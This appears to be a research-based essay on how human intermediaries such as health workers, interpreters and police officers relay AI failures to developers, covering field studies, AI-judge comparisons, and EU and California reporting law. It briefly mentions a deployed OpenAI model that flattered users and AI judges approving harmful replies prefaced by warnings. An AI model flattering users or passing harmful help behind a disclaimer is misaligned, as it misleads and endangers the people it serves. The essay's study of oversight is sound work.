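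Professional interpreters' biggest advantage was in avoiding "false fluency", the use of a word that is wrong or doesn't exist. It made up 13.6% of errors with professional interpreters, 31.6% with untrained interpreters and 35.9% with no interpreter, according to *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of the research. These errors are particularly dangerous because a doctor who doesn't speak Spanish may have no reason to doubt a confident translation.

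The study doesn't show that an untrained interpreter is worse than none, since ten visits are too few to distinguish 20% from 22%. Results also depend on who does the interpreting. In *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study of another emergency department, raters judged about half of all errors important. Flores and colleagues didn't assign interpreters at random, and they measured possible rather than actual harm. It is also unclear how well their findings apply to languages other than Spanish, as *Primary Care Perceptions Among Spanish-Speaking Populations* notes.

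AI intermediaries are most like hospital interpreters when they explain to one side what the other means. A health worker who tells the company what "the baby is on the road" means is interpreting, and the company may be unable to check her explanation. The evidence from hospitals suggests that training would help her do this better, and that years of experience may not replace it. This matters because many intermediaries are volunteers who learned on the job.

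The comparison with interpreters is weaker when the goal is to change a model. An interpreter succeeds once the doctor understands the patient, but the health worker can explain the phrase perfectly to the company and still see no change in the chatbot. If the company does fix it, every later patient who uses the phrase benefits, not just one family at a time as with an interpreter. Studies of interpreters therefore can't show how much harm a good report to a developer prevents.

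### The projects that never reach users

Most evidence about intermediaries comes from deployed models, including the eight deployments that Dennison and colleagues studied, so it leaves out projects that never reached deployment. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 72% of AI projects for social good never leave research and development. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) points out that papers often describe only the problems that a team overcame, so published accounts may also make deployment look easier than it was.

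Majumdar and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers and added their own experience, covering 38 projects in all. Majumdar's *Why AI Built to Help Gets Shelved* reports that almost every interviewee had worked on a project that never left the lab, and that technical failure was rarely the main reason. University researchers need to publish papers, and months of engineering for a charity may not produce one. The charity's staff often have to fit the project around their normal jobs, and grants rarely cover years of maintenance. One team spent months on a project before learning that its partner had never collected the necessary data.

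Intermediaries helped some projects overcome these obstacles. In an HIV prevention project, social work researchers who had a long relationship with drop-in centres recruited participants and delivered the programme themselves. But one interviewee warned that relying on well-connected people makes it harder for newcomers to start a project.

Such examples don't show that intermediaries generally make projects succeed. Even if every surviving project had one, this would mean little if nine in ten failed projects did too, and nobody seems to have counted how many did. The interviews can't settle the question, because the researchers recruited people who had published papers, most of them academics in richer countries. Even the failures in the sample come from people who had succeeded elsewhere.

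Looking only at surviving projects can also hide harm that intermediaries prevented. One interviewee described a senior official who was enthusiastic about using AI for wildlife conservation, but the rangers told the researchers that they needed better shoes and guns, not AI. If an objection like this stops a useless project, the project counts among the 72% that failed, even though the rangers have done what a good intermediary should. The fair test would also miss their contribution, because it could compare only deployed models.

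## When do intermediaries distort the message, and could software replace them?

Intermediaries can change a message as they pass it on, sometimes without telling anyone. In the most closely observed case, Dutch police intelligence officers whose job was to explain a model's crime predictions ended up replacing the predictions. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* describes the case and draws on 31 months of fieldwork, from October 2016 to April 2019. One of the researchers spent 565 hours observing the officers' work, mostly at a station in a large city, and held 33 formal interviews.

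### From messenger to curator

The Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, divided the Netherlands into small squares and estimated how likely a burglary, car theft or other common crime was in each. It used 47 variables, such as the average house price and the time since the last burglary, and coloured the riskiest squares on a map. The police built it themselves, partly to control which data it used, and left out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

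Evaluators of a 2015 trial recommended that intelligence officers explain CAS's predictions to the local managers who decided where to send patrols. Until then, the officers had mostly searched databases for colleagues, a low-status job that required no knowledge of technology or police work. The data scientists who built CAS worked in another building and met the officers about twice a year. The managers, one of whom told an officer, "You lost me at http," kept away from the system.

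At first the officers acted as messengers. Every week they clicked through 168 time slots and copied each prediction, such as a burglary on Monday between 12:00 and 16:00 in a named neighbourhood, into a document. They didn't know what the predictions were based on or what the managers needed, so they left nothing out. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

The officers then tried to become interpreters. They wanted to know the reason for each prediction because the right response depended on it. One officer explained that if an area was on the map because of past crimes, patrols might help, but if it was there because of its wealth, the police should warn residents to protect their homes. The officers asked the data scientists for a tool that showed these reasons and got a list of the variables. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car break-ins in a place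 where cars weren't allowed, a data scientist replied that the place "really was a parking area".

They had more success with the police themselves. They showed patrol officers printed predictions and asked what was happening there, and they searched crime reports for possible causes. This helped them work out why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. If a family was out from 08:00 to 18:00, the report gave the whole period, but CAS apparently counted only the start time. They also cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations, and added details such as outdated locks nearby or the names of possible suspects.

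The managers liked the new version and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. The station later won a national award after burglaries fell by 47% in a year. Managers gave CAS much of the credit, though nobody had made a comparison that could show whether the model, the officers or something else caused the drop.

In the end the officers became curators, choosing for themselves what the managers should see. They used an Excel tool that analysed past crimes, took account of the whole period given in each burglary report, and produced results they could check. They gave managers a single slide of advice without saying where it came from. Their head of department said they should keep such choices "away from police management". The managers usually followed the advice and never noticed that it no longer came from CAS.

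### Was it a failure?

The researchers attribute the change to the model's opacity, since the officers couldn't inspect the reasoning they were supposed to translate. This is probably only part of the explanation. CAS used logistic regression, a fairly simple method that gives each variable a weight, so the data scientists could probably have listed the variables that contributed most to a prediction. One officer said that even a top three would have been something. Such a list wouldn't have explained why crimes happen, but it might have shown the officers whether past burglaries or local wealth had raised the score. The data scientists didn't provide one, partly because they believed the model's reasoning was beyond human understanding.

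Some of the officers' corrections were sensible, such as using the full time range given in a burglary report, but others are harder to defend. The officers deleted burglary predictions for areas that had no burglaries the week before, although a warning about a quiet area may be the model's most useful output. They also added suspects, which put back the kind of personal information the developers had left out to prevent profiling. The study describes no role for the neighbourhoods' residents, who had the most to lose if someone was wrongly named as a suspect.

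Nobody seems to have tested whether the officers' advice was more accurate than CAS, so the switch may have made policing better or worse. Hiding the switch was more clearly a failure, because the managers couldn't judge the advice properly without knowing its source, and the data scientists had little reason to repair a model they thought the station was using. In a separate study, Fest et al. found that data professionals in the Dutch police used their own discretion and were aware of public values, but often played down their responsibility.

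### What gets lost on the way to the developer

Information can also change on its way from the community to the developer. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed participation brokers and found that the messy, contextual information people provided was hard to fit into the structured data that machine learning requires. Unequal power within the projects made this harder.

In the invented clinic, the health worker might record the woman's message in a spreadsheet as "labour, urgent", which an engineer could use to train a classifier. But the entry leaves out that only people in one district use the phrase, and that the woman thought the clinic had dismissed her and may never write again. Her reaction is a reason to make the chatbot ask when a message is unclear, but an engineer who saw only the label wouldn't know about it. The health worker could easily keep the full story next to the label, though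 someone at the company would still have to read it.

Cooper and Zafiroglu want brokers to educate users and speak up for them, and to pay attention to frustration and dissent among people a system affects indirectly. But their evidence comes from the brokers, who may not know what the participants thought was missing.

A community's purpose in joining a project can also get lost. Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, interviewed 16 people from community organisations about 14 AI projects, only two of which reached deployment. One interviewee had submitted several ideas to a technology company's grant scheme, and the company chose one that wasn't their organisation's priority. The grant paid for three months of work by a student team, which led to a publication but no working tool. Another interviewee's organisation wanted Indigenous people to use a language model in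 their own language. Its university partner got publications, but the community didn't adopt the model.

These organisations had contributed a great deal. One measured grass at about a thousand points to provide training data. An interviewee at another was suspicious when a student team reported accuracy above 90%, and warned that the model might have fitted its training data too closely to work on new cases. Staff of a maternal health project had to win over people who feared that a request for their phone number was a scam.

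When projects disappointed them, many interviewees lowered their expectations and came to value what they had learned, or the publicity. They may well have been sincere, but a funder who asks only at the end whether a project was worthwhile could hear "yes" and never find out what the organisation had originally wanted.

The two deployed projects were a chatbot for farmers and a platform for detecting misinformation during elections. In both cases, the organisation started the project to meet its own need and helped choose the solution. Organisations started seven of the 14 projects, including these two, and none of the seven started by others reached deployment. This fits the interviewees' wish that researchers would come to them first, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance, and some projects were still running. Having an organisation start the project also wasn't enough on its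 own, since five of those seven hadn't reached deployment.

### Objections to relying on intermediaries

An intermediary who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to soften bad news, but dependence doesn't always prevent criticism. Internews was one of Meta's Trusted Partners when it published its critical review of the programme. Money from a third party may help, but it brings its own pressures. *Funding AI for Good* (2025), an analysis of 35 funding documents, describes funders' agendas as crucial in shaping the projects they fund.

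Members of a community also disagree with each other, so no one person can speak for all of them. For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), two native speakers per country judged whether each of 300 videos was harmful. On kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the Italian pair scored 0.65, the Swedish pair 0.48 and the French pair 0.42.

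People who share a language may also live under different laws. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the Canadian team judged Cantonese replies from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had already expired in Canada. An intermediary can report such differences instead of choosing a side, and a developer can consult more than one person. Many failures aren't in dispute, since Italian speakers, for example, are unlikely to disagree about whether "ha" is a verb.

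Intermediaries can become gatekeepers, as the Dutch officers did, even when they mean well. For *More Than 1v1*, Shi and Choo (2026) worked with five families and three speech therapists on a system that analysed home videos of parents with young children. The therapists wanted to soften its assessments before parents saw them and remove labels such as "Poor" that could hurt or mislead parents. Shi and Choo warn that this can turn into paternalism, because parents may want the information the experts held back. They recommend making the filtering visible and open to challenge. The Dutch managers did not know that their advice came from a spreadsheet, so they could not ask why.

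The work is often unpaid and can be distressing. For *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), unpaid graduate students rated 400 model outputs, including some harmful ones, each in English, Chinese and Hindi. The researchers told them what they would be reading and that they could stop at any time. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, points out that people have long asked marginalised communities to give their time and labour for free. *'AI for Good' Partnerships Can Make AI Better* (Joshi, 2024) argues that social organisations' expertise makes models safer and that these partnerships should do more to reward it. Payment would make the arrangement fairer, but it wouldn't make the content less upsetting. Reducing how much of it people have to read might help more.

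Finally, a company can publicise a partnership while ignoring the partner. One of Lin and colleagues' interviewees complained that the most important thing is often "to have AI in the title", even if the result is a 300-page report that nobody can use. Organisations can refuse to take part. An interviewee who worked with refugees told companies that wanted to test products to wait for the organisation to call them. But an organisation that leaves gives up whatever influence it had. It may do better to stay and publish what it asked for and what the company did. The six Myanmar organisations did something similar when they published an open letter correcting Zuckerberg's account of who had detected the chain messages.

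### The case for using AI instead

AI could avoid some of these problems. A model can read reports in dozens of languages at any hour and at a low cost per message, without wages or protection from violent content. It could also group thousands of complaints by theme in minutes, a job Italian Wikipedia's editors did by hand. If a company has no Hausa speaker on duty at midnight, an immediate but imperfect translation may be much better than a perfect one the following week. Some organisations have already moved in this direction, including Meta with content moderation and Mozilla with its translation bot.

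No published study appears to have measured how well AI sorts users' reports of another model's failures, or how much money this would save. But several 2026 studies have tested how well AI recognises the harms and mistakes that native speakers recognise, a skill this sorting requires.

Some results are encouraging. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri compared GPT-4o's safety judgements with those of human annotators on a 5% sample of their data in 12 South Asian languages. Kappa ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, which is fairly good agreement. Agreement was lower in the TikTok study. Google's Gemini scored 0.46 against the final human labels for Italian videos, 0.36 for Swedish and 0.29 for French. These scores were between 69% and 74% of the agreement between the two native speakers in each country. Another model, Qwen, scored only about 0.18.

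In a joint exercise led by Singapore, government bodies compared an AI judge with human annotators in ten languages. In six of the languages, the two disagreed on more than 5% of replies, including 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so a lack of training data can't fully explain the disagreement.

Most often, the judge had approved a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The chatbot mentioned legal considerations but explained what the test would need. The AI judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator thought it encouraged the user to go ahead. The exercise tested older models and didn't name the judge, so a newer judge might do better.

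*JuICE* (2026) used much newer models and comes closer to an intermediary's daily work, though it covers cultural and linguistic mistakes rather than harm as such. It recruited 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh to look for errors in 1,050 chatbot replies. Some errors were subtle. A story set in Bangladesh might put a character in a coffee shop when local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. A story set in Indonesia might describe a city as smelling pleasantly of jasmine, which many Indonesians associate with funerals.

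None of the models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the full list of confirmed errors. It found 55% of them, and 46% of what it flagged matched a confirmed error. The models had the most trouble when a reply left out essential cultural context. Even the strongest found only 19% to 31% of these omissions, perhaps because there is no wrong word to notice. When one model was given definitions and examples of each kind of error, it caught more of the subtle ones but also raised more false alarms, and its overall score barely improved.

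The native speakers also missed many errors. They marked an average of about 2.3 per reply, while the final list contains about seven. The models must therefore have found many errors that people overlooked but confirmed when they saw them, which is a good reason to use both people and models. The native speakers came mainly from universities, so older or less educated people might have noticed different things.

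### Sharing the first model's blind spot

A second model may make the same mistake as the first. If the clinic's chatbot responds to "the baby is on the road", which means labour, with advice about traffic, a model trained on similar text could easily approve that advice. Translating the message into English first might not help, because a literal translation would carry the same mistake.

Translation can also change how a reply comes across. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, native speakers reviewed labels that a colleague had based on machine translations. The German reviewers disagreed that *praxisnah*, translated as "practical", was praise. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, GPT-4o rated more replies as harmful when it read Igbo and Swahili material in English translation.

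The same researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a second judge. It rated fewer replies as harmful than GPT-4o did in every lower-resource language they checked. The disagreement doesn't show which model was right, so someone who knows Igbo has to read the replies. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* relied on native speakers for this reason, although it didn't test how an AI judge would have performed. Its annotators also disagreed at first, and changed 341 scores after discussion.

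The other main argument against AI intermediaries is that a community can't hold them to account. Patients can question a health worker, complain to her employer or stop confiding in her. If a model misrepresents them, they have to complain to whoever runs it. That may be the developer, which would then control both the chatbot and the reports about what is wrong with it. Shi and Choo also warn that a model can sound like an expert without having an expert's accountability.

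Human intermediaries can also avoid accountability, as the Dutch officers did for some time. Software has an advantage here because its operator can record every report the software receives and every decision it makes, and can rerun a report after a complaint. But this helps a community only if someone outside the company can see the records.

The evidence is better for letting AI translate and group reports than for letting it decide which ones matter. Checking only the items that a model flags won't reveal the errors it missed, and in *JuICE* those were at least half of the errors people had found. The health worker could have a model sort 500 of the chatbot's replies overnight, but she should also read some of those it marked as harmless.

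## What does oversight of deployed models need from intermediaries?

Overseeing a deployed model means finding its failures and getting them fixed while people are using it. Intermediaries can find many of these failures, especially those that tests and automatic monitoring miss. But their reports achieve little unless somebody has to answer them, and as of December 2026 the law rarely requires an answer. In the EU and California almost anyone can report a problem, but only the EU's rules on illegal online content clearly entitle the person who reports it to a decision.

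### What tests and monitoring miss

Before release, a developer can test only the uses it has thought of. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) describes interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about language models in law, education and journalism. People in the Global South tended to use the models for more complex work, sometimes in place of a lawyer or teacher they didn't have. In Singapore's small claims tribunals, a chatbot gives legal information to people who have no lawyer there to notice its mistakes, because lawyers don't take part. None of the companies that Popken and Raman spoke to said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once.

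Automatic monitors check real conversations after release, but only for signs that somebody chose in advance. The exchange about the baby on the road contains no threat, no banned word and no complaint. The record also ends before any harm occurs, because the woman puts down her phone and goes into labour at home. If she thinks the clinic has dismissed her, she may not reply to an automatic message asking whether the advice helped. The health worker can find out what happened by visiting her or talking to the midwife.

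Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at a February 2026 event covered in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). The local expression for "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water", so a system that relies on the literal translation could miss an emergency. She was describing a risk and did not cite a case in which a patient was harmed.

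### The chance that a failure gets fixed

A failure gets fixed only if somebody notices it, reports it, makes the developer understand it, and persuades the developer to act. A simple model multiplies the four chances:

P(fixed) = P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(understood) × P(acted on)

Suppose, using invented figures, that people notice 80% of a deployed model's failures and report only 10% of the ones they notice. If the developer understands half of those reports and acts on half of the ones it understands, it acts on 2% of all failures (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). An intermediary who knows where to send a report and how to explain it might raise reporting to 50% and understanding to 90%, which would bring the total to 18% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5). If the developer then acted on only 5% of the reports it understands, the total would fall back to about 2%.

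| Out of 1,000 failures | Noticed | Reported | Understood | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediary | 800 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Intermediary | 800 | 400 | 360 | 180 |
| Intermediary, but the developer acts on 5% | 800 | 400 | 360 | 18 |

The model helps show where money would do the most good. Raising a step's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the result by 10, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 multiplies it by only 1.25. In the first row, reporting has the most room to improve. In the last row, the developer's willingness to act has the most room, and perfecting it would multiply the number of fixes by 20. Oversight of OpenAI's flattering model failed at this step, since the testers had noticed the problem and told the people in charge.

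The model is too simple, partly because it gives each failure only one chance of being fixed, whereas a common failure gets many. If 50 people each have an independent 2% chance of getting the same fault fixed, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With three people it is about 6%, and an intermediary who raised each person's chance to 18% would bring it to about 45%. Intermediaries should therefore matter most for failures that few people encounter, such as one involving a phrase used in only one district. But the chances are often not independent. If nobody at the company reads the language, all 50 reports may fail for the same reason.

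The steps also affect each other. People who get no answer stop reporting, as two of Meta's Trusted Partners did. If reporting in the last row dropped back to 10%, only 0.36% of failures would get fixed, which is worse than having a more willing developer and no intermediary. The model also counts a spelling mistake and a missed emergency equally, and leaves out how long a fix takes and the repairs a clinic can make itself with a glossary or a filter.

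### What the law requires

The table sets out the main reporting routes in the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act and in California's law on the most powerful models. None of these laws specifies which language a person may report in.

| Route | Who may use it | Must anyone answer that person? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of illegal content, Digital Services Act | Anyone | Yes, the platform must give its decision |
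| Complaint to an authority, AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | The Act sets no deadline for a reply |
| Serious incident report, AI Act | The provider and sometimes the deployer | The authority must act, but it need not reply to whoever noticed the incident |
| Critical safety incident report, California | Developers and the public | No |

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It requires platforms to give users a point of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Any moderator or nurse can notify a platform of content they consider illegal, and the platform must confirm receipt and tell them its decision "without undue delay", though the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

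Under this law, national regulators can also make an organisation a "trusted flagger", whose notices platforms must handle first. Meta, by contrast, chooses its own Trusted Partners. Applicants must have relevant expertise, be independent of the platforms and be based in an EU country. The last requirement would probably have excluded the six Myanmar groups. Individuals can't apply, so a volunteer moderator would need to work through an organisation.

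The largest platforms must publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language, along with indicators of accuracy. LinkedIn published its error rates under these rules. But Amharic, Burmese and Arabic aren't official EU languages, so a platform can comply without publishing anything about its moderation in those languages. The larger limitation is that these notices concern illegal content, while a chatbot's bad medical advice or a mistranslated asylum statement is often legal.

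Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the provision. The authority must take complaints into account and follow its own procedures, which might include a reply. But the complainant needs grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act, and a chatbot can give a harmful answer without its provider breaking any rule.

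Public authorities have a firmer claim to an answer from each other. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises AI built into very large platforms, as well as many systems whose provider also made the underlying model. If a national authority suspects a breach and asks the AI Office to look into it, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give its reasons if it won't, but the person whose complaint prompted the request has no right to that answer.

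Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release, using data from deployers or "other sources". A health worker's list of odd replies could be one of those sources, but nobody is required to ask her for it. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. It could include a question about how providers collect reports from field staff and in which languages.

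The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if somebody has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This period can begin when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so it may start when a nurse tells her hospital. Under draft guidance from September 2025, a provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer if the provider doesn't answer the deployer within 24 hours (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*).

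The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls incident reporting an early warning system, but it doesn't oblige providers to report lesser incidents. If the woman in labour ignored the advice about traffic and reached a midwife in time, the clinic would have a useful early warning but probably no serious incident to report.

Most of this has little practical effect yet. The monitoring and incident rules cover only high-risk systems, and the 2026 regulation postponed the rules that define and govern those systems. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, many systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes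 significantly. A chatbot that only answers general health questions may never count as high-risk.

Some duties apply now. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must notify the AI Office of serious incidents, a separate duty described in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Under the ban's recitals, providers should correct misuse that people report, so a user's report carries some legal weight in such cases. The Act also requires providers and deployers to support AI literacy among staff and others who operate systems for them. This literacy duty could cover volunteers who teach farmers to use an app, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

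California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for these reports. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines such incidents narrowly. The definition covers events such as a loss of control of a model that causes injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but it would not cover a chatbot that misread women in labour at a hundred clinics.

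Anyone who reports an incident must explain why it meets the definition and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, which an outsider will seldom know. The Office "shall review" developers' reports but only "may review" the public's. The reports are exempt from public records requests, although the Office must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) objected that the law leaves out disinformation and discrimination.

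A clinic may find a less prominent part of the law more useful, which requires the developer to publish contact information and a list of supported languages with each new frontier model. The health worker could then point out that the company claims to support her language. The company still doesn't have to answer her or employ anyone who can read what she wrote.

### Proposals for better channels

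*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing from computer security, where many companies invite outsiders to report flaws. It calls for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who report them in good faith, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it may affect. Models trained on similar text may have the same blind spot, so one report about "the baby is on the road" could help several developers.

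Large developers share some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes their agreement as narrowly limited to national security and public safety risks, such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A warning about a misunderstood phrase would probably fall outside the agreement.

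A flaw report suits a researcher who can reproduce the problem and describe the settings, but the health worker may have only one screenshot. She would probably need someone to help her complete the form, and a system designed only for researchers might reject her report as incomplete.

Under Principle 31 of the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), a grievance mechanism should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of continuous learning. Mechanisms that companies run themselves should also be based on dialogue with the people they are meant for. At the clinic, "accessible" would mean that the woman knows she can complain and can do so in her own language, even if she can't read well. "Predictable" would mean she knows roughly how long each stage will take.

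These criteria are a better guide to receiving complaints than a flaw report is, but a company can meet most of them without fixing anything. Only the criterion about learning covers using one woman's case to help the next patient. The principles also don't bind companies by themselves.

Regional testing networks can find failures without waiting for complaints. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, founded by research and civil society groups from several countries, started in February 2026 with projects on multilingual tests, gender-related harms, public procurement, evaluation methods and health information systems. Chenai Chair, from the Masakhane African Language Hub, said at the launch event that a farm advice tool with a male voice might increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. An ordinary test of the tool's answers would not examine this hypothesis.

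Covering everyone would be hard. Masakhane works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. At the same event, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how careful, community-led testing could extend to thousands of languages and be sustained. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, one of the founding institutions, pointed out that several such networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. Kenya already belongs to the official network of AI safety institutes, but Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, notes that differences in capacity persist and that shared tests may not reflect local languages and conditions.

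None of these networks can order a developer to repair a model. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe." The network's procurement project may therefore matter more than its tests. A health ministry that buys a chatbot can require in the contract that the company answer field staff, and can withhold payment if the company ignores them.

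The UN treaty on women's rights offers another way to apply pressure. Governments report on their own progress every four years, and NGOs can submit "shadow reports" on what the official version leaves out. *Friction and AI Governance* (Nadesan, 2023) suggests AI governance could learn from this process. A developer might publish how it handled complaints, and intermediaries could publish their own account alongside. Local women's groups needed help to take part in the UN process, so an organisation called IWRAW guided them through the reports, booked flights and went with them to Geneva. A shadow report also needs a committee that reads both versions and asks questions.

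### Deadlines, figures and pay

Setting a deadline for developers to reply to complaints is probably the easiest improvement, provided a form letter doesn't count as a reply. The developer should have to say what it decided and why, even when it decides to change nothing. The AI Act's incident rules set shorter deadlines for some more serious events, and a complaints channel could do the same, allowing a day for a danger to life and perhaps two weeks for an ordinary error. Any deadline for repairs should apply to a temporary fix, such as a filter, and allow more time for retraining.

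Publishing response times by language would show which language communities are waiting, which Meta's overall median doesn't. But response times can mislead without the number of reports. A language with two reports, both answered the same day, looks better served than one with 500 reports and a few delays, but it may have so few reports because it has no intermediary. Developers should therefore also publish the number of reports and the share that led to a change.

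Whether an intermediary is worth paying depends heavily on what the developer does with the reports. Suppose an intermediary costs $16,000 a year in a place where 100 failures occur. With the invented chances above, the number of fixes rises from two to 18, so each extra fix costs $1,000. If the intermediary does the job equally well but the developer acts on only 5% of the reports it understands, fixes rise from 0.2 to 1.8, and each extra fix costs $10,000.

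It seems best to pay intermediaries for their time. A fee for each report would reward them for sending trivial ones, and a fee for each accepted report would reward them for sending only what the company wants to hear. Developers could contribute to a common fund that a third party distributes, so that no company could cut off a critic's funding.

### Pausing a feature and going round the intermediary

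Reddit's and Mozilla's volunteers had no way to shut a system off, but some field staff in Europe may get one. From December 2027, the AI Act's rules on human oversight will require that listed high-risk systems can be stopped by the person overseeing them. Deployers will also have to give that person suitable training and authority. A hospital could assign the task to a nurse, but it could also choose a manager who never sees patients.

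Pausing makes sense when the expected harm of leaving the feature on exceeds the loss from turning it off. This means *pH* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the fault is real, *H* is the harm it would do before anyone fixed it, and *C* is the loss from the pause. If *H* is 20 times *C*, a pause is worthwhile when *p* is above 5%, so an intermediary needn't be certain before acting.

But *C* can be very large. Switching off the language model at PROMPTS would leave the helpdesk with thousands of extra questions a day. A narrower power would usually be better. The health worker could send all messages about pregnancy to a midwife while the chatbot kept answering questions about opening hours. The pause could end after three days unless the clinic or developer extended it, and whoever ended it early would have to record a reason.

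Patients also need a way to complain without going through the intermediary, who may misunderstand them, soften the report, or be the subject of the complaint. The clinic could display contact details for someone outside its staff, and someone independent could occasionally compare a sample of patients' messages with what the health worker passed on. That check would have revealed much sooner that the Dutch police officers had switched from CAS to a spreadsheet. Direct complaints will often be harder for a developer to understand, so the person who receives them needs to know the language too.

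### Cost and abuse

The strongest practical objection is cost. A developer can't employ a fluent liaison for every language its model can produce, and a small charity may struggle to employ one at all. Unless staff numbers grow, a priority channel also makes everyone outside it wait longer. Developers could reasonably start with the languages they list as supported. A company that advertises support for Hausa, for example, should be able to find somebody who can read a complaint in it. Companies might respond by shortening their lists, but that would at least warn clinics that the dropped languages aren't supported.

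People could also abuse these powers. A government might use a trusted channel to remove its critics' posts, a competitor might invent faults to get a rival's feature paused, and anyone can now use a language model to write hundreds of plausible complaints. The Digital Services Act offers some protection. After a warning, platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones. Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on their notices, and regulators can revoke their status.

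The same safeguards can harm honest intermediaries. Checking identities keeps out impostors, but it may frighten away a health worker who fears her employer or an activist who fears the police. A rule against unfounded reports can punish someone whose correct reports the company did not understand, like the partner who reported "go kiss him". So before suspending an intermediary, a company should have someone who knows the language and the place review the rejected reports.
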